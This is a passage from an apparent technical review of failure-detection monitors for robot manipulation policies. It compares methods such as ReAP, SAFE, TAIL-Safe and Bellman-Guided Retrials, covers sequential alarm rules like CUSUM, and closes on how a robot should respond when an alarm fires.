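| ReAP detector | Copied | 0.465 | 0.669 | 0.946 |
| ReAP detector | Rising | 0.671 | 0.744 | 0.450 |

Labels that mark the first frame as failing caused very late alarms here, although one might expect early ones. This is possibly because the labels also raise the scores of successful attempts that look the same early on. The team sets its thresholds from successes, so the thresholds would rise too. For SAFE-MLP, the rising label made alarms earlier but lowered balanced accuracy, so it would be a bad choice for someone who only wants to sort finished attempts.

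The full ReAP monitor also has a predictor that uses the proposed action chunk to estimate the detector's internal summary of the scene after the robot carries out the next few actions. The detector scores that estimate, and the monitor raises an alarm if either the present score or the predicted score crosses its threshold. When the team substituted a chunk from another attempt at the same task, the predictor's time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.683 to 0.618, so the prediction does depend on the actions.

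At one threshold setting, the full monitor caught 62 of 75 OpenVLA failures and raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successes. With π0 on the same ten tasks, it caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms in 3 of 90 successes.

ReAP also compares its detector with Robometer, the progress and preference model from the previous section. After further training on the same recordings, Robometer scored 0.669 in time-weighted accuracy on OpenVLA and 0.714 on π0, while ReAP's detector scored 0.671 and 0.750. Robometer took 109 milliseconds per reading, and the detector took about 10. The small specialised model did at least as well as the large general one when outcomes were available for the policy being monitored.

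ReAP's advantage shrinks on policies and tasks that were not in its training data. It scored 0.629 on OpenVLA when trained on π0's attempts, compared with 0.701 when trained on OpenVLA's. On three tasks left out of training, it scored 0.568, not far above the score of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

On a real two-armed robot, ReAP scored higher than the other monitors on the plate-stacking and cube-picking tasks, but SAFE-MLP did better on cloth folding. Each test had 40 attempts. The robot recorded alarms without stopping, so the results don't establish how many failures interrupting it would have prevented.

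### Progress that rises and falls

Ordinary value estimation has trouble with policies that retry. Dropping a cube moves the task further from completion, and picking it up again moves the task closer. But in a recording that ends in success, the Monte Carlo return improves by one at every step, even while the cube is lying on the table. The critic can learn that the drop was a setback only from comparisons across many attempts.

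Time limits cause a second problem because a policy may run out of time just before a retry that would have worked. The recording is then labeled a failure, just like one with no hope of success. Wang and colleagues call the critic's resulting pessimism "truncation bias." The failure label is still correct if the critic is meant to predict success within the time limit rather than eventual success, but the critic then needs to know how much time is left.

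Their alternative comes from control theory, where liveness means that a system eventually reaches its goal. Let l(s) be −1 when the task is complete and 1 otherwise. Let s′ be the next state, and let the discount γ be slightly below 1. Then

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min{l(s), V(s′)}

Lower values are better here. The minimum passes the value of the best future state back to earlier states instead of adding up rewards. If the value at completion is −1, the value k steps earlier is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.993, the setting for the simulated tasks, V is −0.86 ten steps before completion, about 0 at 99 steps and 0.51 at 200. An engineer can estimate the number of steps remaining with k = log_γ((1 − V)/2).

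Under this formula alone, every step of a timed-out attempt still gets a value of 1, the value for never reaching success. Wang and colleagues therefore train twice, first on successful attempts only and then on all attempts, using the values from the first round in place of l(s).

Suppose a failed attempt includes a good grasp followed by a slip, and in successful attempts the same grasp comes 100 steps before completion. The first round gives that grasp a value of about 0.01, and the second round carries that value into the failed attempt. A state 50 steps before the grasp then gets about 0.3 instead of 1. The steps after the slip stay near 1 unless they resemble part of a successful attempt. Camera images never match exactly, so this relies on the network giving similar values to similar images.

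The team tested the critics on recordings of π0 moving a bowl, the diffusion policy fitting the nut, and a person folding a towel with a remotely controlled arm. The first percentage in each cell is the share of frames in the final stretch of successful attempts, after any setbacks, for which the critic estimated that less time remained than the whole stretch lasted. The second is the share of frames in timed-out attempts for which the critic estimated that more time remained than the task usually takes.

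| Task | Liveness | TD(0) | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 98% / 92% | 77% / 99.7% | 70% / 99.9% |
| Nut | 73% / 89% | 59% / 93% | 56% / 93% |
| Towel | 64% / 92% | 24% / 6% | 20% / 99% |

A critic can score well on the second percentage by being too pessimistic, the same mistake that copied labels encourage, because the measure counts every frame of a timed-out attempt as hopeless, including the healthy beginning. The lower liveness figures may therefore be partly a good sign. However, 92% on the bowl task means that only about 8% of the frames in failed attempts, or 19 steps out of 250, received an estimate within the usual length. If those attempts went well for longer than that, the critic still judged much of the healthy part hopeless.

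In the nut task, a bad value can be a useful warning in one attempt and a false alarm in another. In one attempt, the value turned bad at an off-centre grasp, a few steps before the nut slipped out for good. In another, it turned bad at a poor grasp, but the nut hit the peg, shifted into a proper position in the gripper and went onto the peg. A monitor with a threshold below both values would have interrupted both attempts.

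This value is also difficult to use for deciding when to stop, because it measures how far away success is rather than how often success follows. If a certain grasp leads to success in one attempt out of ten, the first round of training includes only that one. Taking the minimum then favours the optimistic value, whereas a monitor should account for the other nine attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the values can be too optimistic where failed and successful attempts look alike. They did not use the critic to interrupt a running robot.

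### Early aborts in Leave no Trace

The idea of ending an attempt when a critic's score falls too low goes back at least to *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to make training easier. A robot that learns by trial and error often gets stuck, for instance by pushing an object out of reach, and then someone has to put everything back. The paper calls this a hard reset.

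In their method two policies learn together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns its reward by returning to the starting state. Before the robot executes an action a in state s, the program checks whether

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

When the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability that the reset policy can still reset the robot after action a. If Q_reset is too low, the robot does not take the action and the reset policy takes over, which is called an early abort. The program requests a hard reset only after the reset policy has failed a chosen number of times in a row.

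Raising Q_min makes the robot more cautious. In a small grid world, an increase from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated task of pushing a puck, where Q could range from 0 to 100, raising the minimum to 80 cut them by 33% with nearly the same reward. For a simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff, a minimum of 10 was enough to avoid 69% of the hard resets of ordinary training. (The paper's sentence has "early aborts" there, but ordinary training has none, so it presumably means hard resets.)

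In puck pushing, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training, which uses a hard reset after every attempt. It needed half as many hard resets but learned somewhat more slowly. With the running robot, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned a substantially higher final reward, probably because the robot spent less time stuck below the cliff.

Setting the minimum score, Q_min, too high can prevent learning. Eysenbach and colleagues used an ensemble, a group of critics with different random starting weights. In the grid world, they tried aborting when the average score or the lowest score fell below Q_min, and with a high Q_min the robot never solved the task. It explored efficiently only when an abort required every critic's score to be below Q_min. An unfamiliar but harmless action can get a low score, and if the program keeps blocking it, the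 robot never learns that it is harmless. On the more realistic simulated tasks, the choice of rule made little difference, but with a single critic the robot failed to learn puck pushing and still needed many hard resets.

All of these experiments were simulated. The method also treats every hard reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. And as the paper points out, the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

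Q_reset would be a weak monitor for a finished policy, since it would not flag an arm that waits above the blue cube with an empty gripper. Several monitors from 2026 still make a similar check before an action, but they check a different quantity, and the policy no longer learns. ReAP scores the predicted result of an action chunk, and *TAIL-Safe* checks whether an action keeps the robot inside a safe set. Neither cites *Leave no Trace*, so it may not have influenced them.

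### The safe set in TAIL-Safe

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, define safety through conditions that a grasping task is likely to need:

- **Visibility:** the object is well inside the camera's view, with a higher score near the centre.
- **Recognisability:** the scene resembles the demonstrations, judged by the policy's own visual features.
- **Graspability:** the proposed action brings the gripper close to the position and angle of a good grasp.

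A small network called WeightNet combines the three scores into a weighted sum and subtracts a learned threshold. The result, h(s, a), is positive if the situation is acceptable now. The weights have to change during the attempt because the gripper hides the object as it closes. The combined score classed none of 152 successful attempts as safe with equal weights, and all of them as safe with WeightNet.

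The critic then looks ahead for the lowest point:

Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, a′)}

Here a′ is the policy's next action. If h will be 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 over the next four steps, Q is already about −0.2 at the first step. The higher values can't offset the −0.2 the way they could in a sum. The zero level set is the boundary where Q = 0, and the safe set contains everything with Q ≥ 0. Unlike the preference scores in the previous section, this score has a zero point with a definite meaning.

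To collect failures without damaging the robot, Ahmed and Begum built a digital twin, a realistic 3D copy of the scene made from 100 photographs. They ran about 500 attempts per task in it, moving objects by up to 5 cm and turning them by up to 30 degrees. About 40% failed.

*TAIL-Safe* gives two versions of the training target. One assigns +1 for success or −1 for failure at the end of each attempt and discounts that value backwards with γ = 0.99. A final −1 therefore makes every earlier target negative, even those from the healthy beginning, although the target can shrink to −0.37 a hundred steps before the end. The other version uses only the lowest future h. Under it, the dropped cube could keep a positive score until time ran out, because it remains visible, recognisable and easy to grasp. Whether the critic would catch that failure may depend on which target it was trained on.

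#### Correcting an action

When Q is negative, the program changes the proposed action slightly in the direction that raises Q fastest:

a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖

∇Q is the gradient of Q with respect to the action. The program repeats this change until Q reaches zero, or halts if Q is still below zero after ten changes. The design limits Q's slope to 2.5, so one change can raise Q by at most 0.125. An action with a Q of −0.3 therefore needs at least three changes.

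Correcting unsafe actions requires more from a critic than detecting them. Ahmed and Begum also trained a plain classifier of safe and unsafe steps, which had an AUROC of 0.987. But its score was almost flat among unsafe actions, so following its gradient brought only 6.9% of them back to safety, as judged by the *TAIL-Safe* critic. That critic has an extra training term that makes Q highest at actions from successful attempts and lower around them, so the correction has a gradient to follow.

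On a real Franka arm, Ahmed and Begum ran 50 attempts per task with the monitor and 50 without. Success rose from 25% to 100% at picking out a piece of candy and from 20% to 100% at putting an object in a bowl. The arm needed fewer than one correction per attempt on average. If the 100% rates are accurate, no correction caused an attempt to fail. However, some of the reported rates are questionable because they don't give whole numbers of attempts, since 25.0% of 50 is 12.5 and a simulated rate of 23.3% of 200 is 46.6.

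#### Does it guarantee success?

In their conference abstract, Ahmed and Begum describe a safe set from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed", but in their longer text they claim only empirical assurance. That assurance depends on the critic's accuracy and on conditions that match the training data.

The correction in *TAIL-Safe* is meant to raise Q, the critic's prediction, which makes the robot safer only if that prediction is right. The correction is inspired by Nagumo's theorem, which says roughly that a system stays inside a set if its motion at the boundary never points outwards. Applying the theorem requires a model of how the robot and objects move, which *TAIL-Safe* doesn't have, so the theorem does not establish that the correction keeps the robot safe. The paper's proof that each correction raises Q also has a gap, because it uses a limit on how steep Q is where it needs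 a limit on how quickly the steepness changes.

The experiments can't support a guarantee either. A system that fails 5% of the time would get through 50 attempts without a failure about 8% of the time. In the real tests, the objects' positions and orientations stayed within the same ranges as in the training attempts, and Ahmed and Begum report that predictions become unreliable outside those ranges. The method also assumes a deterministic policy, which always proposes the same action in the same situation, so it doesn't directly cover a VLA that samples its actions.

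The critic's AUROC of 99.3% is not a fully independent measure, because the labels for individual steps come from the method's own safety scores. The time available for a correction is also uncertain, because the paper gives the warning time as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. At 20 commands a second, 23 milliseconds is less than half a control step.

Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail. Ahmed and Begum argue that a situation between two safe ones is probably safe too, so they limit Q's slope. This is reasonable while the arm moves through open space, but at contact, a few millimetres can determine whether the gripper holds the cube or closes on a corner and loses it. The digital twin doesn't simulate contact forces well enough to distinguish these cases, and it had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot.

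## Turning a running score into an alarm

A critic can easily misjudge the few millimetres that decide whether the gripper holds the cube, so stopping the arm at the first bad score would often be a mistake. Most monitors combine several readings before raising an alarm. Waiting prevents some false alarms, but it also gives a real failure time to get worse.

### Five ways to combine readings

Let x_t be the score at reading t, where higher values are worse. For a critic that predicts success, x_t could be 1 − V or 1 − Q. Suppose the score is about 0.1 while the stacking goes well and about 0.7 after the red cube slips. The last column shows which reading after the slip sets off the alarm.

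| Rule | Alarm condition | Memory | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad reading | x_t ≥ 0.4 | 1 reading | 1st |
| k bad readings in a row, k = 3 | x_t, x_(t−1) and x_(t−2) all ≥ 0.4 | k readings | 3rd |
| Mean of a sliding window, w = 8 | (x_t + … + x_(t−7)) / 8 ≥ 0.4 | w readings | 4th |
| Decaying sum, λ = 0.8 | D_t ≥ 2, where D_t = λ·D_(t−1) + x_t | Every reading, with weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on | 4th |
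| Cumulative sum (CUSUM), a = 0.4 | W_t ≥ 1, where W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + x_t − a) | Back to the last time W was 0 | 4th |

The rules differ more when the bad readings are interrupted. If the third reading after the slip looks healthy, the run rule restarts its count from zero and raises its alarm at the sixth reading. The window and the decaying sum reach their thresholds at the fifth reading, and this CUSUM also reaches its threshold at the sixth.

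A longer window smooths out more noise but takes longer to react. If healthy readings average m₀, failing readings average m₁ and the threshold is h, the average over a window of w readings crosses the threshold after about w(h − m₀)/(m₁ − m₀) failing readings. Doubling the window therefore doubles the delay. In a decaying sum, λ sets the effective window length, which is the sum of the weights, 1/(1 − λ), or 5 readings when λ is 0.8.

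Factories used rules like these long before robot researchers did. Lai's *Control Charts Based on Weighted Sums* studies inspection schemes that stop a production line when a weighted sum of recent measurements reaches a fixed level. The weights never increase with a measurement's age. Equal weights give the sliding window, and shrinking weights give a decaying sum with a cut-off. The run rule also fits if bad readings count as 1, good readings count as 0, and the sum of the last k readings must reach k. The logistic regression that Lee and colleagues apply to their last eight scores is similar, but its weights are learned from data.

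### How often healthy attempts produce a run

Suppose again that a monitor wrongly marks 10% of healthy readings as bad, each independently of the others. Over the 100 readings of a healthy cube-stacking attempt, at least one bad reading is almost certain. Two in a row occur in about 60% of healthy attempts, and three in a row in about 8%.

Waiting for the third reading adds little delay if readings are frequent. On a robot that takes 20 steps a second, with a reading every four steps, the third reading arrives 0.4 seconds after the first. With a reading every ten steps, the spacing Lee and colleagues used in their simulated kitchen, it arrives one second after the first, which is long enough for an arm to knock over an object it has just dropped.

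The 8% figure is too low for a real monitor, because mistakes tend to come in runs. A shadow that makes the cube look as if it is outside the gripper will probably still be there 0.2 seconds later. If 10% of readings are still wrong overall, but each wrong reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, three wrong readings in a row occur in about 73% of healthy attempts. Measuring only the overall error rate would not reveal this difference, because the rate is 10% for both monitors.

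Spacing readings further apart makes them less alike but delays the alarm longer. It is safer to count how many recorded successes contain a run of three than to calculate that number from the error rate.

### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page published CUSUM in 1954 as a way to decide when a production process needs correcting. For each reading, the method takes the evidence of trouble, subtracts a fixed allowance for the amount expected when nothing is wrong, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the method resets it to zero.

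Take five readings with an allowance of 0.3 and an alarm level of 0.6:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Evidence minus allowance | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The alarm comes at the fifth reading. An ordinary sum of the third row would be only 0.4 by then, because it would still include the good readings from the start. In a long attempt without the floor at zero, 38 good readings before the slip could push the sum so far below zero that the attempt would end before the bad readings brought it back to zero.

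The allowance also cancels the unknown constant in preference scores. If a preference model adds 0.05 to every reading, an allowance based on recorded successes will also be 0.05 higher, so the alarms will not change.

#### Measuring the evidence

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the standard version, in which the evidence from a reading is a log-likelihood ratio:

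ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

Here f₀(x) is the probability of reading x in a healthy attempt, and f₁(x) is its probability after something has gone wrong. This version needs no separate allowance, because ℓ is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it.

Suppose 10% of readings are bad in healthy attempts and 70% are bad after a slip. A bad reading then adds ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.95, and a good one subtracts 1.10. The total tends to fall by 0.79 per reading in a healthy attempt, stopping at the floor of zero, and to rise by 1.03 per reading after a slip. One good reading cancels a little over half of a bad one, whereas under the run rule it cancels all the bad readings before it.

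An alarm level of ln 1,000, or 6.9, keeps false alarms to about one per 1,000 healthy readings or fewer. Four bad readings in a row reach it, and so do five bad readings with two good ones among them. The average delay is roughly the alarm level divided by the average rise per reading, which is 6.9/1.03, or about seven readings. A robot that takes a reading every four steps at 20 steps a second would have a delay of about 1.3 seconds.

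Xie and colleagues illustrate the effect of the alarm level with simulated measurements whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 after measurement 500, while individual measurements typically vary by about 1. The change can't be seen by eye, but CUSUM with an alarm level of 2 detects it 60 measurements after it occurs. An alarm level of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it produces a false alarm at measurement 112.

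#### The connection with Wald's sequential test

CUSUM grew out of a method for reaching a decision with as little data as possible. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), Abraham Wald presented a test that takes observations one at a time instead of fixing their number in advance. According to the abstract of his *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), an investigator sets two acceptable risks of error, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between the courses of action.

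For a robot, the courses could be "carry on" and "stop". The test adds up the log-likelihood ratios until their sum reaches an upper or a lower limit. If α is the acceptable risk of stopping a healthy attempt and β is the acceptable risk of clearing a failing one, the limits are approximately

upper = ln( (1 − β) / α )

lower = ln( β / (1 − α) )

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25. In the previous example, these limits would stop the robot after two bad readings at the start, or clear the attempt after three good ones.

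Wald's test assumes that an attempt is either healthy or failing throughout, so three good readings would clear the attempt and end the monitoring long before the cube slips at reading 38. CUSUM instead starts a new test every time the current one favours "healthy". It sets the lower limit at zero and the upper limit at the alarm level, and the test restarts whenever the score returns to zero.

*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Lorden extended this kind of result to changes that occur at an unknown time. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), he proposed simple stopping rules that become close to optimal as false alarms become rarer. Xie and colleagues explain that he showed this for CUSUM, measuring delay under the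 worst possible readings before the change. Later researchers proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure.

For a given rate of false alarms, stopping at a single bad reading gives the best chance of catching a change at the reading where it happens. Its average detection delay is worse because it ignores all earlier readings.

#### Where a robot breaks the assumptions

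These proofs assume that readings are independent and the engineer knows how likely each reading is before and after the change. Neither is true of a typical robot monitor. If three readings contain the same mistake, CUSUM adds the same evidence three times. The alarm level of 6.9 would then produce more false alarms than calculated, so an engineer has to set the level from recorded attempts.

Some attempts fall between healthy and failing. *Beyond boundaries* notes that Wald's test can be slow in such cases, sometimes needing many more observations than a fixed-length test. In the cube example, an awkward attempt with 36% bad readings would give a log-likelihood ratio that averages almost zero. Its CUSUM would wander up and down, and whether it reached the alarm level would depend largely on chance.

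Recoverable errors are the hardest to handle, because the theory assumes that a change lasts. Suppose the policy usually picks up a dropped cube within two seconds, or ten readings. A monitor that raises an alarm after seven readings on average would usually interrupt before the new grasp. Ten readings after a slip add about 10.3 to the total, so the alarm level would have to be higher than that to let most recoveries finish. The monitor would then take more than two seconds to stop an arm that was never going to recover. If the readings look the same whether or not the arm will recover, no way of adding them up can avoid this tradeoff, and the monitor needs a score that separates the slips this policy corrects from those it doesn't.

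### SAFE: learning how to add up the evidence

*SAFE* jointly trains the score and the method of combining readings. It also tests whether one monitor works on tasks not in its training data, which matters because people can give a VLA new instructions at any time.

#### What the monitor receives

The monitor takes its input from the VLA's last layer, just before the VLA converts its internal numbers into actions. OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that writes its actions as tokens, produce one list of numbers per token. *SAFE* tried the first list, the last list or the average, and kept whichever worked best on validation attempts. For π0, which refines a chunk of actions in several passes, *SAFE* made similar choices across the actions and the passes.

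The team had reason to expect this to work because they had plotted the features of π0-FAST on simulated tasks in two dimensions. Features from failing attempts gathered in one region, even when the tasks were different. In one attempt, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. But the same kind of plot for a real robot showed no clear separation, possibly because its failures were more varied.

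#### Two ways to combine the readings

The first version, SAFE-MLP, uses a small network with two layers. It gives each reading a value between 0 and 1 and adds the values up:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Here e_t is the VLA's features at reading t, g is the network, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps each value between 0 and 1. Training needs only the final outcome of an attempt. The target for s_t is t, the largest total possible, if the attempt failed, and 0 if it succeeded. The penalty is the distance between s_t and its target, summed over all readings.

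This penalty makes training put far more weight on early readings than late ones, because in an attempt of 100 readings, the value from reading 1 is part of all 100 totals and the value from reading 100 is part of only one. The penalty also grows linearly, so the best value for a situation that occurs in both failed and successful attempts is 0 or 1, depending on which kind of attempt has more weight. The total is then roughly a count of the readings that looked more like failure than success, and an engineer shouldn't read it as a probability.

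The total also never goes down, so even a healthy attempt slowly builds up a score. The team therefore uses conformal prediction to fit a threshold that changes with time to successful attempts. Suppose healthy readings add 0.1 each, readings after a slip add 0.8, and the threshold at reading t is 0.1t + 3. After a slip at reading 38, the total crosses the threshold at reading 43. If the policy recovers after four bad readings, no alarm sounds, but the extra 2.8 stays in the total. One more bad reading later would set off the alarm, whereas a CUSUM would return to zero after enough good readings.

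The second version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a long short-term memory network, which keeps an internal summary of past readings and updates it with each new one. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 at each reading, and training pushes every score towards the attempt's final outcome. In principle, the network can learn to lower the score when a good grasp follows a slip. But training doesn't reward it for doing so in attempts that later fail for another reason.

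#### The tests

The simulated tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks with 50 attempts each, and eight tasks from SimplerEnv with 100 attempts each. The real tests used a Franka arm running π0-FAST on 13 tasks, such as placing a green block on a yellow one or unfolding a cloth. The team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each task.

For each test, the team randomly chose some tasks as "unseen" and kept every attempt at them out of training. They held out three of the ten LIBERO tasks, three of the 13 real tasks, and one of the four SimplerEnv tasks for each of two robots. They repeated this with different choices and averaged the results.

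On LIBERO, the simulator stops an attempt when the robot succeeds, so only failures reach the time limit. This would have given a running total an unfair advantage, because even a monitor that only counted seconds would separate successes from failures perfectly. The team therefore cut every attempt at a task to the length of the shortest one before calculating AUROC. Anyone who tests an accumulating score on recordings needs a similar precaution.

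The table gives AUROC for the highest score in each attempt. The last column gives the best result from any other method on unseen tasks, and that method varies by row.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP, seen / unseen | SAFE-LSTM, seen / unseen | Best rival, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.75 |
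| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.87 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.60 |

Averaged over the four simulated tests, SAFE-MLP scored 0.78 on unseen tasks and SAFE-LSTM scored 0.77, while the best competing method scored 0.74. That method compares the current features with stored features from past successes and failures. The gap is modest compared with the variation between repeats, since SAFE-MLP's standard deviation on unseen π0 tasks, for example, was 0.12.

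The methods that performed best in the second and third rows sample ten possible actions from the policy at every reading and measure how much those actions differ. This makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. *SAFE*'s networks add less than a millisecond, so they are much easier to use on a working robot.

The last row matters most for someone with a real robot. SAFE-MLP scored 0.87 on familiar tasks, though that may be slightly high because the team used the same attempts to choose its settings. On new tasks, its score fell to 0.64. A stopping rule based on a ranking that weak would either miss many failures or interrupt many successes. Learning how to add up the evidence can't make up for features that no longer separate good attempts from bad ones.

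#### When the alarms came

The team also watched the failed recordings and marked when a person would have stepped in. SAFE-MLP often raised its alarm before that point. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after only one timestep.

Alarms at the first timestep probably reflect a starting position or a task that the policy tends to fail, since nothing has gone wrong yet. They could be useful if the robot can ask for help, but returning the arm to its starting position would be pointless because it is already there. Training weights early readings heavily, which may explain part of this result.

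How early the alarm comes depends on the policy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, SAFE-MLP usually raised its alarm very late or missed the failure when the policy was OpenVLA. Some failures also give no early sign. In several recordings, the human observers saw nothing wrong until time ran out.

As with ReAP, the alarms never stopped the robot, so how many attempts a stop would have rescued remains unknown.

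### Bellman-Guided Retrials: comparing progress with an expert's

*To Err is Robotic* (Du, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, Bellman-Guided Retrials, which requires no recorded failures. It estimates how long an expert would need to finish from the current situation and checks whether that time is falling as fast as it should.

As noted earlier, this critic's estimate of the steps remaining barely changes when the robot drops a cube, because an expert could quickly pick it up. But the estimate should fall by one with each step. If the critic predicts that 40 steps remain, it should predict 30 ten steps later. If it predicts 45 instead, the attempt is 15 steps behind. A fixed threshold would probably miss the rise from 40 to 45, but the 15-step shortfall is easy to detect.

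#### The comparison

The critic learns from the same successful demonstrations as the policy. Every step before success has a reward of −1 and the final step has a reward of 0, so V is the number of remaining steps with a minus sign. If the robot keeps up with the expert, V should rise by k over k steps. The basic rule triggers a retreat when

V(s_(t−k)) > V(s_t) − k

In the example, V was −40 and is now −45, and k is 10, so the left side is −40 and the right side is −55, a difference of 15. The name comes from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation should equal the reward from the next step plus the value of the situation that follows.

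The rule uses only two readings, but it is equivalent to adding up the shortfalls in a sliding window of k steps. Each step's shortfall is one step minus the progress made. In the sum, the intermediate readings cancel and only the first and last remain. Delays more than k steps old therefore have no effect on the alarm. A constant error also has no effect, so a critic that always predicts ten steps too many gives the same alarms as one without that error.

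An arm that hovers over the blue cube with an empty gripper makes no progress, so it falls one step further behind with each step. This rule can catch a stall that the correlation rule tested with Robometer would miss.

Du and colleagues argue that looking back also helps when the robot gets into an unfamiliar situation. The critic may give a strange value for the current image, but its prediction from k steps ago was sensible because it was based on a normal image. In their tests, mistakes produced sudden inconsistencies between the current value and the earlier prediction. This is encouraging, but the method could still miss a problem if the critic happened to give an unfamiliar image a good value.

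#### Allowing for uncertainty

The basic rule would interrupt any robot that was even slightly slower than the expert. In practice, the critic predicts the fraction of the task completed and spreads its prediction over 50 bins of 2% each. The program combines the current prediction with the one from 20 steps, or one second, earlier to get a distribution of the progress made between them. It triggers a retreat only if the mean of that distribution plus two standard deviations is below the expected progress.

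For a task that takes the expert 200 steps, 20 steps should add 10 percentage points. If the estimated gain is 2 points with a standard deviation of 3, the upper bound is 8 and the robot retreats. With a standard deviation of 5, the upper bound is 12 and the robot carries on.

The critic's training creates some tolerance. The training target spreads each correct answer over three neighbouring bins, so even a critic that reproduced its targets perfectly would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for the difference. In the 200-step task, the program would then step in only if the robot gained less than about 5.4 points in a second, so it would not interrupt a policy working at 60% of the expert's speed.

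The calculation also treats the errors in the two predictions as independent. Predictions from images taken a second apart often share the same error, which cancels in the difference. The calculated uncertainty is then too large, so the program interrupts later than it needs to.

The critic's input is only camera images, without the arm's joint positions. If it also received joint positions, it might learn to treat a raised arm as progress even when the gripper is empty.

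#### Trying something different

After an alarm, the arm withdraws from the object and the policy tries again. A policy that has failed at one grasp may repeat it, so the program records the arm's position at each alarm and steers later attempts away from those positions.

The method samples several action chunks from the policy, ten in simulation and three on the real robot. It measures how close each chunk's planned path comes to any recorded failure and chooses the chunk that stays farthest away. If three chunks would pass within 1, 3 and 6 cm of the failed grasp, the robot takes the third. This requires no retraining, and one recorded failure is enough to change what the robot does.

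This works best when the object stays still and offers several places to grasp it. If an object rolls after a failed grasp, the recorded position may be where the gripper now needs to go. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure is unsuitable for scenes that change a lot. It could also work poorly for a small cube, where the correct grasp may be only a centimetre from the failed one.

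#### Results

The simulated tasks were lifting a shower caddy while an invisible obstacle blocked some of its handles, and lifting a variety of objects. The team ran 100 attempts with each of three separately trained versions of the policy. On a real Franka arm, they ran 20 attempts per condition with toy kitchen objects, some covered in slippery film. The base policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations that contained very few recoveries.

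The method raised success by more than 20 percentage points on average in simulation and by more than 50 on the real arm. With 20 attempts, 50 points means ten more successes, too many to attribute to chance. The method also more than doubled the success rate at opening a cabinet door, where the policy often got stuck pushing the handle too near its pivot. The team lost access to the cabinet before they could test the other versions of the method on it.

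To check whether the robot simply benefited from more tries, the team also made the arm retreat at regular intervals, based on how long an expert usually takes. The monitor gave a higher success rate than these timed retreats in all but one comparison. The difference is clear in the average number of steps to success when lifting simulated objects, with a failed attempt counted as the full 400 steps.

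| Objects | Policy alone | Retreats at intervals | Monitor, ordinary retries | Monitor, steered retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 171 | 184 | 160 | 136 |
| New | 198 | 202 | 172 | 172 |
| Chosen to be difficult | 246 | 232 | 192 | 177 |
| Average | 205 | 206 | 174 | 162 |

Retreating at intervals saved no time on average and slowed the robot on objects it had trained with. Most of the improvement comes from the monitor's timing. Steering away from earlier failures helped with training objects and difficult ones but made no difference with new ones. It helped most with the caddy, where the policy otherwise kept returning to a blocked handle.

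The simulated time limit did not count the steps spent retreating, which favours every method that retreats. This can't explain the monitor's advantage over retreating at fixed intervals, but may exaggerate its advantage over the policy alone. On a robot with a strict deadline, an unnecessary retreat would do more harm than it did here.

Most retreats began before an expert would have finished grasping and lifting the object. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the monitor detects bad grasps early, and in some recordings it clearly did. But some of the interrupted grasps might have held. The success rates combine attempts the monitor rescued with any it spoiled, so they don't show how often it interrupted a grasp that would have worked.

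## Choosing what the alarm does: stop, hand over, retreat or reset

When Du and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm, the arm always backed away and tried again. Other robots pause, adjust a single movement, call a person or give up. The choice matters most when the alarm is false. In the cube example, suppose a false alarm comes at reading 39, just as the arm starts down towards the dropped cube. A one-second pause would barely delay the new grasp, but ending the attempt would turn a success into a failure.

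### From a pause to giving up

The least disruptive response is to pause, holding the arm still while the cameras keep running. A pause helps when the problem is likely to clear on its own, such as a hand blocking the camera, and when the delay does no harm. An arm that pauses while tilting a jug keeps pouring, and one that pauses over a conveyor belt misses its object. If the gripper is empty and the cube is lying on the table, pausing only wastes time.

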